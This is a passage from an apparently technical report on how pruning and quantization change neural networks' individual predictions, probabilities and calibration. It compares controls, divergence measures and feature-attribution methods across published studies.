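In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026) rounded the weights in the main layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, to 8 bits and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 49.5%, against 49.6% for the 16-bit original, but about 420 answers (5.0%) changed. Khan and Allan Kevin T call this the noise floor of their study, since the 8-bit copy is the reference for all their other comparisons. Part of the change comes from storing the rounded weights in bfloat16. The 5.0% measures the effect of a very mild compression, so it should be treated as a higher floor than the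 one found by running the unchanged original twice.

The figure also can't be carried over to other models. Dutta and colleagues found that GPTQ at 8 bits changed only 0.39% of Llama-2-70B's answers on MMLU. The two studies used different rounding methods, but the models also differ. Qwen3-0.6B gets about half its questions wrong, and answers with small margins are easy to change. If one-shot pruning changes 5% of a small, uncertain model's answers, this may show only that the model's margins on those questions were small. The engineer needs to compare the pruned model with a mildly perturbed copy of the same parent, tested on the same items.

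A stricter control is to change the weights at random by as much as the compression does. Khan and Allan Kevin T measured the average error that 4-bit rounding causes in each weight matrix, then added random noise with the same average error to the original weights. Rounding changed 51% of the answers relative to the 8-bit copy, while five noisy copies changed between 45% and 68%. Rounding was no worse than random noise of equal size here, but the noisy copies varied so much, despite having the same average error, that a single one would be a poor control. The nearest equivalent for pruning is to remove the same number of weights at random, several times, and compare the results with those of the chosen pruning method.

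### Majority predictions and PIEs

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, dealt with random variation by training many networks. They trained 30 unpruned networks and, for each sparsity, 30 pruned ones. For an image $x$, let $m_0(x)$ be the class that the unpruned networks predict most often, and $m_t(x)$ the class that the networks pruned to sparsity $t$ predict most often. The image is a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if the two differ:

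$$\text{PIE}_t(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_0(x) \neq m_t(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like churn, this needs no correct labels. Majority voting removes much of the noise from random seeds. Suppose 70% of all unpruned networks would call an image a cat and 30% would call it a fox. Two networks picked at random disagree on it with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. But a group of 30 rarely has a majority for fox, and two separate groups of 30 have different majorities only about 2% of the time.

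The method works less well on ambiguous images. If networks split 55% to 45% between two labels, two single networks disagree with probability 0.495, and two groups of 30 still disagree with probability about 0.41. Such an image can easily be counted as a PIE even if pruning had no effect on it, so PIE counts have a noise floor that depends on how many ambiguous images the test set contains.

A second limitation is that PIEs don't reliably show where a particular pruned copy disagrees with its parent. Hooker and colleagues trained the pruned networks from new random weights and removed weights gradually during training, so none of them has a parent among the unpruned networks. A PIE is an image on which networks pruned this way tend to give a different answer from unpruned ones, but a particular copy may well agree with its own parent there. The copy may also disagree with its parent on images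 that aren't PIEs. For example, if 29 of 30 unpruned networks give one answer and only 17 of 30 pruned networks do, the majority answer is the same, but 13 pruned networks give the other answer.

### How many PIEs are due to pruning

Hooker and colleagues counted PIEs among the 50,000 test images of ImageNet. They also did so for networks whose weights they had converted from 32 to 16 bits, which hardly affects accuracy. The last column of this table subtracts the 16-bit count from each of the others:

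| Networks | Accuracy (%) | PIEs | Share of images (%) | Difference from 16-bit count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned, 32-bit | 76.68 | – | – | – |
| Unpruned, 16-bit | 76.65 | 2,019 | 4.0 | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 1,819 | 3.6 | −200 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 2,193 | 4.4 | 174 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 3,073 | 6.1 | 1,054 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 5,136 | 10.3 | 3,117 |

The 2,019 PIEs found with 16-bit storage most likely come almost entirely from comparing two separately trained groups of 30 networks. Accuracy moved by only 0.03 points, so it would be strange if the storage format itself had changed the majority prediction on that many images. According to the appendix, the 16-bit networks were trained in 32 bits and converted afterwards without further training. If Hooker and colleagues had converted the same 30 baseline networks, the two sets of majority predictions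 would be almost identical and the count would be close to zero. But they report training a separate population of networks for each form of compression. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, but it fits the calculation above, in which ambiguous images keep producing different majorities.

On that reading, pruning accounts for none of the PIEs at 30% sparsity, about 8% at 50%, about a third at 70% and about three-fifths at 90%. These shares are rough because the floor varies from one pair of groups to the next, probably by a couple of hundred images, given that the count at 30% sparsity was 200 below it. Subtracting the floor also ignores images that would have become PIEs for either reason. Comparing two groups of 30 unpruned 32-bit networks would measure the floor directly, but the row for unpruned networks has no PIE count.

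The counts for the other two datasets are less informative. CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, has 114 PIEs at 30% sparsity, 144 at 50%, 137 at 70% and 216 at 90%, but there is no count for a quantized group to compare them with. On CelebA, where the networks distinguish blond from dark hair in about 20,000 photographs, two 8-bit versions have 404 and 414 PIEs, while the pruned networks have 555 at 30% sparsity and 3,229 at 90%. Pruning seems to have a visible effect at lower sparsity on CelebA, although 8-bit storage is a slightly less neutral control than 16-bit.

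The large excess at 90% sparsity is evidence that pruning changes predictions systematically. At 30% or 50%, however, most PIEs are images on which unpruned networks also disagree with one another, so a list of them should not be treated as a list of images that pruning damaged. This may be one reason people also find many PIEs hard to label.

### Retraining without removing weights

Many pruned copies have also trained for longer than the networks they are compared with. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) give an example in *As easy as PIE*. They applied the PIE definition to text, with 30 networks in each group, and compared eight pruning methods on BERT and the BiLSTM, an older and much smaller design that reads a text in both directions. Their datasets include IMDB, a set of film reviews that the network classifies as positive or negative, and AAPD, a set of abstracts to which it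 assigns any of 54 subjects. In AAPD, a difference on a single subject makes an abstract a PIE. Here are some of their results for the BiLSTM, as the percentage of test items that are PIEs.

| Data, choice of weights, retraining | 20% sparsity | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, smallest weights, continued | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| IMDB, random weights, continued | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 29 |
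| IMDB, smallest weights, rewound | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| AAPD, smallest weights, continued | 39 | 41 | 37 | 34 | 69 |
| AAPD, smallest weights, rewound | 26 | 32 | 38 | 56 | 83 |

In the rows marked "continued", the surviving weights keep training from their current values after each round of pruning. On IMDB, the share of PIEs stays at 5% from 20% to 90% sparsity. If removing weights caused the PIEs, removing four and a half times as many should change their share. Removing the smallest weights or random ones also makes no difference to the share, at least up to 70% sparsity. On AAPD, the share of PIEs falls slightly as sparsity rises to 90%.

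The training schedule is a better explanation. Tropeano and colleagues trained each network fully, then pruned it and retrained it for just as long, three times over. A network in the "continued" rows has therefore had four times as much training as the unpruned networks. In the "rewound" rows, the surviving weights were reset to their initial values after each round, so the final weights come from only one training run. Those rows begin much lower, at 2% on IMDB and 26% on AAPD, and then rise with sparsity. Longer training therefore probably explains most of the 5%, but confirming this would require a group of unpruned networks trained for four times as long. With BERT, however, when the smallest weights are removed and training continues, the share of PIEs on IMDB rises from 3% at 20% sparsity to 14% at 70%, which suggests that the removal itself has an effect.

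Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) ran the missing control for image classifiers in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They trained, pruned and retrained a network in the usual cycle, then repeated the whole schedule without removing any weights. The control network trains for the same number of passes through the data, with the same changes in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

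They wanted to know why moderate pruning sometimes improves test accuracy. For VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the control matched the test error of every pruned network that kept more than 1% of its weights. The best networks from each procedure were also close on other tasks. Test errors are in percent, with each pair chosen by performance on separate validation data:

| Network and data | Pruned and retrained | Retrained without removal |
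| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 23.4 | 23.4 |

So the gain in accuracy came from the extra training, not from having fewer weights. But on handwritten digits, one variant of pruning did better than the control. Pruning also did better in 9 of 13 cases when Jin and colleagues deliberately gave some training examples wrong labels, because removing weights made it harder for the network to memorise those labels.

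The control matched the pruned network's average test error, but Jin and colleagues didn't compare individual predictions. Their result therefore doesn't show that a pruned copy gives the same answers as a network retrained without pruning. Engineers can, however, apply the same control to individual predictions themselves.

Suppose an engineer prunes and retrains a parent, and also retrains the parent on the same schedule with all its weights. On 10,000 test items, the pruned copy differs from the parent on 1,050 and the control on 800. Both differ from the parent on 500 of these items, so 550 changed only in the pruned copy and 300 only in the control. McNemar's test works here too, with "changed" in place of "wrong":

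$$z = \frac{550 - 300}{\sqrt{550 + 300}} \approx 8.6$$

Pruning clearly added to the changes, but its net addition is 250 items, or 2.5 of the 10.5 percentage points. Retraining results vary from run to run, so several runs of each procedure give a much safer estimate than one.

A high noise floor means that pruning isn't the main cause of the changes, but they can still do harm. A team that has validated one parent still has 1,050 changed answers to deal with, whereas a team that retrains its model every month already accepts changes on that scale. The table below lists the controls by the question each is used to answer. Later, this report also uses a separately trained network as a baseline for judging whether two networks rely on the same parts of an input.

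| Control | Question it answers | Most useful for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the parent twice, with different batches or hardware | How many answers change through rounding in the calculations? | Every comparison |
| Recompute the final scores in 32 bits | How many changes come from exact ties? | Language models run in 16 bits |
| Make a copy with a very small change to the weights, such as 8-bit rounding | How easily do the parent's answers on these items change? | One-shot pruning |
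| Remove the same number of weights at random, several times | Does it matter which weights the method removes? | Comparing pruning methods |
| Retrain the parent on the same schedule without removing weights | How many changes come from further training? | Copies retrained after pruning |
| Train a second unpruned network from a different seed | How much do separately trained networks disagree? | Networks pruned during a new training run |
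| Compare two groups of 30 unpruned networks | How many PIEs appear without pruning? | PIE counts |

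## Measuring changes in confidence and predicted probabilities

Comparing the original and pruned networks' probabilities reveals changes that don't alter the top choice, which a count of changed answers misses. If the original network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the pruned copy gives it 0.55, both answer "cat", but a program that refers uncertain cases to a person may now refer this one.

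### Four measures of distance

Suppose the parent gives three classes the probabilities $P = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10)$ and the pruned copy gives them $Q = (0.43, 0.47, 0.10)$. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\,(0.07 + 0.07 + 0) = 0.07$$

It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. The KL divergence uses ratios instead of differences, weighted by the parent's probabilities:

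$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i} = 0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.43} + 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.47} \approx 0.0109$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL has no upper limit, because a copy can give almost no probability to a class that the parent thinks possible. It also changes slightly if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (0.465, 0.435, 0.10)$:

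$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M) \approx 0.0027$$

Xu and colleagues turn this into a score for similarity, probability loyalty, which is $1 - \sqrt{D_{\text{JS}}}$, or about 0.95 here. (Logarithms to base 2 would give 0.94, so a report should state the base.)

The example is the second row of this table. In the first row, half as much probability shifts, and in the third, the shift is the same as in the second but starts from a more confident prediction.

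| Parent | Copy | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Probability loyalty | Top choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.465, 0.435, 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | 0.97 | Same |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.47, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0109 | 0.0027 | 0.95 | Changed |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.83, 0.13, 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.0265 | 0.0073 | 0.91 | Same |

KL is highest in the third row because the second class's probability more than doubles, even though the top choice stays the same. So for a single input, a larger KL doesn't mean the answer is more likely to have changed.

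Xu and colleagues' results for BERT show how far labels and probabilities can come apart. All figures are percentages:

| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% of attention heads removed | 80.9 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| Same, then trained further on the task | 83.2 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Same, then distilled from the parent | 84.2 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Rounded to 8 bits after training | 80.7 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
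| Trained with 8-bit rounding | 83.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 |

Further training recovered 2.3 points of accuracy for the pruned copy but brought its probabilities no closer to the parent's. The two 8-bit versions match the parent's labels equally often, but their probability loyalty differs by 7.4 points. Distillation has a built-in advantage on this measure because it trains the copy to minimise KL divergence from the parent. Xu and colleagues care about probabilities because some systems save time by stopping at an early layer once confidence passes a threshold. If pruning shifts confidence, a threshold chosen for the parent no longer works as intended.

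### From KL to changed predictions

Reports on compressed language models often give a KL divergence but not the number of predictions that changed. In October 2026, Felicio tested whether a reader can work out that number from the divergence. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 language models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Of the nine kinds of alteration, three prune weights (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, 187 copies total), one removes layers (24 copies), four are forms of quantization, and one adds random noise to the weights.

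For most of the tests, the parent first wrote out its answers by greedy decoding, and Felicio then ran each copy over that saved text. Parent and copy predicted each token from the same preceding tokens, so one changed prediction couldn't cause others later in the text. The parent answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), MMLU questions, and a mixture of GSM8K problems with MMLU questions machine-translated into Portuguese, and it also continued Wikipedia passages. A fifth set used the real Wikipedia text.

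For any one model and text, changed predictions grew roughly with the square root of KL. The reason is that a small alteration affects the two quantities differently. Pruning shifts the score of token $i$ by some amount $\Delta z_i$. KL is zero when nothing shifts and positive otherwise, so it can't grow in proportion to small shifts. It grows with their square:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_P(\Delta z)$$

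In the second row of the first table, the scores shift by −0.151, +0.161 and 0. Half the variance of these shifts under $P$ is 0.0108, close to the exact KL of 0.0109. In the first row, half as much probability moves and the KL is a quarter as large.

Changed predictions, by contrast, grow in direct proportion to the shifts. Let $g$ be the margin in log-probability and $\Delta g$ its change. The top choice changes when the margin shrinks by more than $g$. If $\rho$ is the share of positions per nat of margin near zero, then

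$$\text{share of changed predictions} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho\,\operatorname{mean}|\Delta g|$$

If $\rho = 0.1$, for example, 2% of positions have margins below 0.2 nats. A shift of 0.2 nats towards zero would change all of those predictions, but only about half of all shifts go towards zero (a median of 50.4% in Felicio's data), so about 1% of predictions change. Since $\Delta g$ grows with the size of the shifts and KL with its square, the share of changed predictions grows as $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$.

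A copy with a quarter of another copy's KL therefore has about half as many changed predictions on the same text, so a drop in KL overstates the drop in changed predictions. In models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding, Felicio found that rounding produced 0.29 to 0.57 times the usual KL, but 0.55 to 0.77 times the usual number of changed predictions.

The fitted exponents ranged from 0.46 to 0.58 across models and texts, so the square root is only approximate. On average, all nine kinds of alteration stayed close to a shared curve. Layer removal was furthest off, with about 5.5% fewer changed predictions than expected from its KL. The approximation is good up to about 0.25 nats but worsens beyond that, and above 1 nat there were about 21% more changes than expected. This limit matters for pruning because most of the pruned copies had a KL above 0.1, and some at 50% to 70%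 sparsity lay beyond the range Felicio used for the fits.

### Why KL doesn't carry over from one text to another

The square-root rule needs a conversion factor that depends on the model and the text. It ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across Felicio's 54 combinations. A reported KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that from 1.3% to 5.7% of predictions changed. For a single model, changing only the text altered the factor 1.6- to 2.6-fold.

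Most of this variation comes from averaging. A report gives the mean KL over all tokens, and the reader takes the square root afterwards. Suppose that on one text every token has a KL of 0.01, while on another a quarter of the tokens have 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both texts have a mean KL of 0.01. But the mean of the square roots, which determines the number of changes, is 0.1 on the first text and only 0.05 on the second. Felicio measures this effect with the ratio

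$$J = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_t \sqrt{D_t}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_t D_t}}$$

where $D_t$ is the KL at token $t$. $J$ is 1 when all tokens have the same KL and falls as the divergence becomes concentrated in a few. The median was 0.38 on GSM8K, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. $J$ accounts for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion factor.

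Averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence before taking the square root causes nearly the same problem. Its conversion factor varied 3.6-fold across models and texts, compared with 4.0-fold for KL. Computing probability loyalty by taking the square root for each input and then averaging avoids this.

### Total variation as an estimate of changed predictions

Mean total variation roughly equals the share of changed predictions, with no need to take a square root. Across the 802 copies, the share of changed predictions divided by mean total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of top tokens changed. The ratio applies only to averages over many tokens, because at a single position the prediction either changes or doesn't.

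To see what this means for someone reading two reports, Felicio compared every pair of copies whose rates of changed predictions differed by at least 10%. The table shows how often each measure gave the lower value to the copy with more changes:

| Pairs compared | KL | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

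KL divergence is adequate for ranking several pruned copies of the same parent model on the same text, but when it is compared across reports, it ranks about one pair in nine in the wrong order.

Felicio derives a ratio of one for an idealised case in which only two tokens compete and small margins are all equally common, but the ratio isn't mathematically guaranteed to be near one in general. In the idealised case, a shift of $\Delta g$ moves $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,|\Delta g|$ of probability, where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the leading token's probability. Adding this up over all margins gives $\tfrac12\rho\operatorname{mean}|\Delta g|$, exactly the share of changed predictions derived above. In real text, large margins are rarer than the idealised case assumes, which raises the ratio, and probability also moves among lower-ranked tokens, which lowers it. The two effects nearly cancel.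 Simulated random noise in the scores reproduced the ratio with a median error of about 3%, so the ratio seems to come from the parent's probabilities, provided that compression shifts scores much as random noise would.

One relationship between total variation and changed predictions does hold without exception. If the top choice changes at a position, the total variation there is at least half the parent's margin in probability, $\delta$. For the second choice to overtake the first, the drop in one and the rise in the other must together cover $\delta$, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the earlier example the margin is 0.10, so a changed choice requires at least 0.05, and the actual value is 0.07. This gives a limit on the overall share of changes:

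$$\text{share of changed predictions} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h}$$

$F(h)$ is the share of positions where the parent's margin is below a chosen threshold $h$. If the mean total variation is 0.01 and 5% of margins are below 0.2, at most 15% of predictions can have changed. In the study, the share of predictions that changed in a copy was typically only 16% of that copy's limit. The limit is therefore too loose to use as an estimate, but unlike the ratio, it is guaranteed to hold.

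### Predictions that failed

Felicio also recorded predictions in advance and tested them on new data. The first test used Python programs that eight of the 19 models wrote, with twelve altered copies of each model.

| Prediction | Models for which it held |
| --- | --- |
| The exponent for KL lies between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Changed predictions divided by total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
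| Total variation divided by the mean root of KL lies between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| $J$ predicts the conversion factor to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The range allowed for total variation was wide, but the actual ratios were between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction failed, though it was too strict, since only 38% of the original model-text combinations would have passed it. The failure still matters for pruning because, on code, SparseGPT changed a median of 21% more predictions than the shared curve implied, and Wanda 12% more. Pruning to 50% spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than most other alterations did, so KL understated the number of changed predictions. Comparing a pruned copy with a quantized one by KL on code therefore risks favouring the pruned copy.

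A second test used three new models, four kinds of text and, for some copies, quantization software that people deploy. The exponent stayed within its range in all 12 combinations. Total variation did less well than before. On code, the median ratio was 0.905 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Felicio also used the ratio from one text to predict changes on another. The median error for Mistral-Nemo was 15.6%, above the registered limit of 10%. KL's errors were larger, between 34% and 53% for the three models. Total variation is the better number to look for in a report, but it can be off by 10% or more.

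If both models are available, Felicio recommends counting the changed predictions, which takes no more computation than calculating either divergence. Storing only the parent's 64 most probable tokens at each position, plus the total probability of the rest, understated total variation by a median of 0.1%, and by 7% at the 95th percentile.

### Distance doesn't measure damage

The section on counting answers described two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B, one 33.3 points worse than its parent on GSM8K and the other 4.8 points better. Both copies also had the same KL, 0.10 nats. KL and total variation measure how much probability has moved, but not whether it moved towards the right answer or away from it. A comparison on saved text also leaves out how one changed token affects the rest of a long answer.

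Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, used total variation to compare quantized models. They tested no pruned ones, but their results show what can go wrong with the measure in practice. They took five language models, rounded their weights in several formats and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary for the token right after each question. These are some results for two 4-bit formats on PIQA, the physical-reasoning test:

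| Model and format | Accuracy of parent (%) | Accuracy of copy (%) | Flips (%) | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teuken-7B, mixed precision | 68.9 | 69.2 | 3.43 | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, uniform | 68.9 | 68.7 | 4.84 | 0.560 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mixed precision | 77.3 | 77.1 | 2.72 | 0.052 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, uniform | 77.3 | 77.2 | 4.08 | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed precision | 78.8 | 77.6 | 3.26 | 0.009 |
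| Mistral-7B, uniform | 78.8 | 76.9 | 4.08 | 0.030 |

Within each model, the format with the higher total variation also has more flips. This does not hold across models, since the uniform copies of LLaMA and Mistral have the same share of flips but LLaMA's total variation is seven times higher. Felicio's ratio of about one does not appear in any of these results.

The likely reason is that the two columns measure different decisions. Each PIQA answer is a phrase, and the model picks the phrase whose tokens are more probable on average. Total variation covers only the token after the question, including tokens that begin neither answer. If a copy becomes more likely to start with a line break, total variation rises even if the copy's preference between the answers stays the same. Qamar and colleagues describe the two measures as complementary and prove that grouping tokens into answers never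 increases total variation. An engineer who cares about the answers should group the probabilities by answer before comparing them.

Total variation is more useful when a model's answers don't change. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-1B answered "True" to every question at every precision. Their accuracy was always 62.2% and no answers flipped, so any effect of compression could be seen only in the probabilities.

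### Why perplexity can stay level

Perplexity stays the same when a fall in one token's probability cancels out a rise in another's. To see whether compression has this effect, Dutta and colleagues compared log-probabilities token by token on Wikipedia text for four quantization schemes. The differences from the original model looked like random noise, with increases about as common as decreases. Noise that averages to zero in the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged, however large it is. They offer this as an analogy and don't claim that compression works exactly this way.

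In a real model the cancellation is incomplete because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose compression adds an independent random shift to every token's score, with a standard deviation of 0.14 nats. The odds between any two tokens then typically change by about 17%. By the variance formula above, KL is at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.14^2 \approx 0.01$, and perplexity rises on average by no more than about 1%. Perplexity is insensitive to small random shifts because its average increase, like KL, grows with the square of their size, while the number of changed predictions grows in proportion to their size.

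The change in perplexity also depends on the text used. On text sampled from the parent, the expected rise in log perplexity is the KL divergence. On text written by people, it is how much further the copy is than the parent from the text's true probabilities, which can be zero or negative even when the copy has moved far from its parent. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting KL alongside perplexity. Across their quantized models, the rank correlation between KL and flips on MMLU was 0.98.

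### Calibration

The measures so far compare a copy with its parent. Calibration compares a network's confidence with how often it is right. Among the predictions a well-calibrated network makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

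Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.90 and gets 80 right, and another 100 with a mean confidence of 0.60 and gets 65 right. The ECE is $\tfrac12 \times 0.10 + \tfrac12 \times 0.05 = 0.075$. The network is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but ECE doesn't distinguish the two because it uses absolute values. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

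Pruning can improve calibration. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 by up to 70%. When they removed individual weights, ECE was below the parent's at every sparsity. When they removed filters or channels, it was lower or about the same up to 40% or 50%, and not much higher beyond that. But the pruned networks trained for another 40 passes through the data and the parent did not, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Checking this would require retraining the parent on the same schedule. The percentages for filters are also less drastic than they sound, since in one of the networks Mitra and colleagues pruned filters only in certain layers of the first of its three stages.

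*Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) compares full and pruned networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The full networks were overconfident and the best pruned ones underconfident. Expected calibration error measured against the true labels was lowest in networks with a high test error. The best pruned networks were better calibrated to labels that included deliberate errors. This would make sense if they had learned how often the labels were wrong. A network that has learned that 20% of labels are wrong will be about 80% confident even on inputs it nearly always classifies correctly.

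Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, where they trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with most of its weights missing from the start. Up to 95% sparsity, accuracy stayed comparable to that of the full network, but overconfidence and ECE increased. Beyond 95%, accuracy collapsed while ECE first fell and then rose again. Because these networks weren't pruned from a trained network, the result isn't evidence about pruning a finished one, but it does show that missing weights don't by themselves make a network less confident.

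For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five models of 4 to 8 billion weights, without retraining, and measured ECE on eight datasets. By their count, pruning worsened calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset:

| Model | Datasets on which calibration worsened |
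| --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 8 of 8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 5 of 8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 4 of 8 |

The two Qwen models became better calibrated on sentiment classification. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy both fell, which narrowed the gap between them. In 30 of the 40 combinations, ECE rose and fell as they removed more layers, without matching changes in accuracy. ECE measured at one sparsity could therefore be a poor guide to ECE at the next.

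A low ECE can be a sign of collapse. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, pruned three models of 8 to 9 billion weights with magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT and layer removal, and tested quantization. ECE tended to improve, most of all in models that could hardly answer any questions. A model that is right 1% of the time with a confidence of 2% has an ECE of only 0.01. Wu and colleagues had corrected the confidences, using a fifth of the questions to learn how often answers at each confidence level were right, so their ECE describes corrected confidence rather than the pruned models' raw probabilities.

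They also looked at short factual questions from the PopQA dataset that the parent had answered correctly and the compressed copy got wrong. Under mild compression, such as pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda, the copies lost 22% to 35% of the parent's right answers. Under mild to moderate compression, their median confidence in the new wrong answers was around 0.4 to 0.6, so a low confidence threshold wouldn't catch most of the lost answers. The copies weren't necessarily overconfident, because a well-calibrated model is wrong on half the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.5.

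### Equal calibration, different confidence

Even perfect calibration in both networks doesn't make them interchangeable. Suppose parent and copy answer the same 1,000 questions as follows:

| Questions | Parent's confidence | Parent right | Copy's confidence | Copy right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–500 | 0.9 | 450 | 0.7 | 350 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.7 | 350 | 0.9 | 450 |
| All | 0.8 on average | 800 | 0.8 on average | 800 |

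Both networks have an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of zero, but confidence has changed by 0.2 on every question, and between 200 and 400 answers have switched between right and wrong. If a service sends every answer with a confidence below 0.8 to a human reviewer, it will send questions 501 to 1,000 when using the parent and questions 1 to 500 when using the copy, so reviewers will have the same workload but see entirely different questions.

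To detect this, an engineer has to compare the two networks one input at a time. A histogram of the changes in confidence works for general use. For a system with a fixed threshold, the most relevant number is the share of inputs that cross it in either direction. As with changed answers, some inputs will cross the threshold even without pruning, so the comparison needs the same controls for ordinary variation.

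## Testing whether the pruned network relies on the same parts of the input

Two networks can give a photograph the same label with the same confidence while relying on different parts of it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, cite a cancer classifier that responded to rulers, which were in the picture because dermatologists already suspected cancer. Suppose the parent network responds to the mole and its pruned copy to the ruler. They agree as long as every malignant mole in the test set has a ruler next to it, but may disagree on a malignant mole without one. Comparing their answers or probabilities on the original test photographs won't reveal this difference, so an engineer has to remove parts of the input and see whether the two networks still respond alike.

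### Finding a few pixels that are enough

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a small set of features $S$ (pixels in an image, words in a text) that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold $\tau$ when everything else is missing:

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $f$ is the confidence in the network's original prediction, and $x_S$ is the input with every feature outside $S$ replaced by its average value in the data. Finding the smallest such set would mean trying every combination of pixels, so they use an approximate search called BackSelect:

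1. Start with the whole image and note the predicted class.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and compute the confidence in that class each time.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers confidence least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels are left, recording the order.
5. Keep the pixels that went last, either enough of them to reach $\tau$ or a fixed share such as 10%.

Here is the search on an invented image of four pixels, which the network calls a cat with a confidence of 0.95.

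| Round | Pixels left | Confidence if this pixel goes | Pixel masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A 0.94, B 0.70, C 0.80, D 0.90 | A |
| 2 | B, C, D | B 0.60, C 0.75, D 0.92 | D |
| 3 | B, C | B 0.40, C 0.65 | C |
| 4 | B | B 0.10 | B |

Keeping half the image means keeping B and C, which give a confidence of 0.92 on their own. BackSelect removes A in the first round, so it never tests A and D together and would miss that pair even if it gave a confidence of 0.96.

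The example takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 runs of the network. An image with $p$ pixels takes $p(p+1)/2$ runs, which is 524,800 for a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 photograph. Processing each round as a batch reduces the time but not the number of runs. In 2020, Carter and colleagues needed 30 to 60 seconds per CIFAR-10 photograph on one graphics processor. A 299 by 299 ImageNet photograph would take about 4 billion runs, so they instead used gradients to estimate which pixels matter least and masked 100 pixels at a time. This finds subsets for 32 photographs in one to two minutes, though the subsets may be larger than necessary.

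### Swapping subsets between networks

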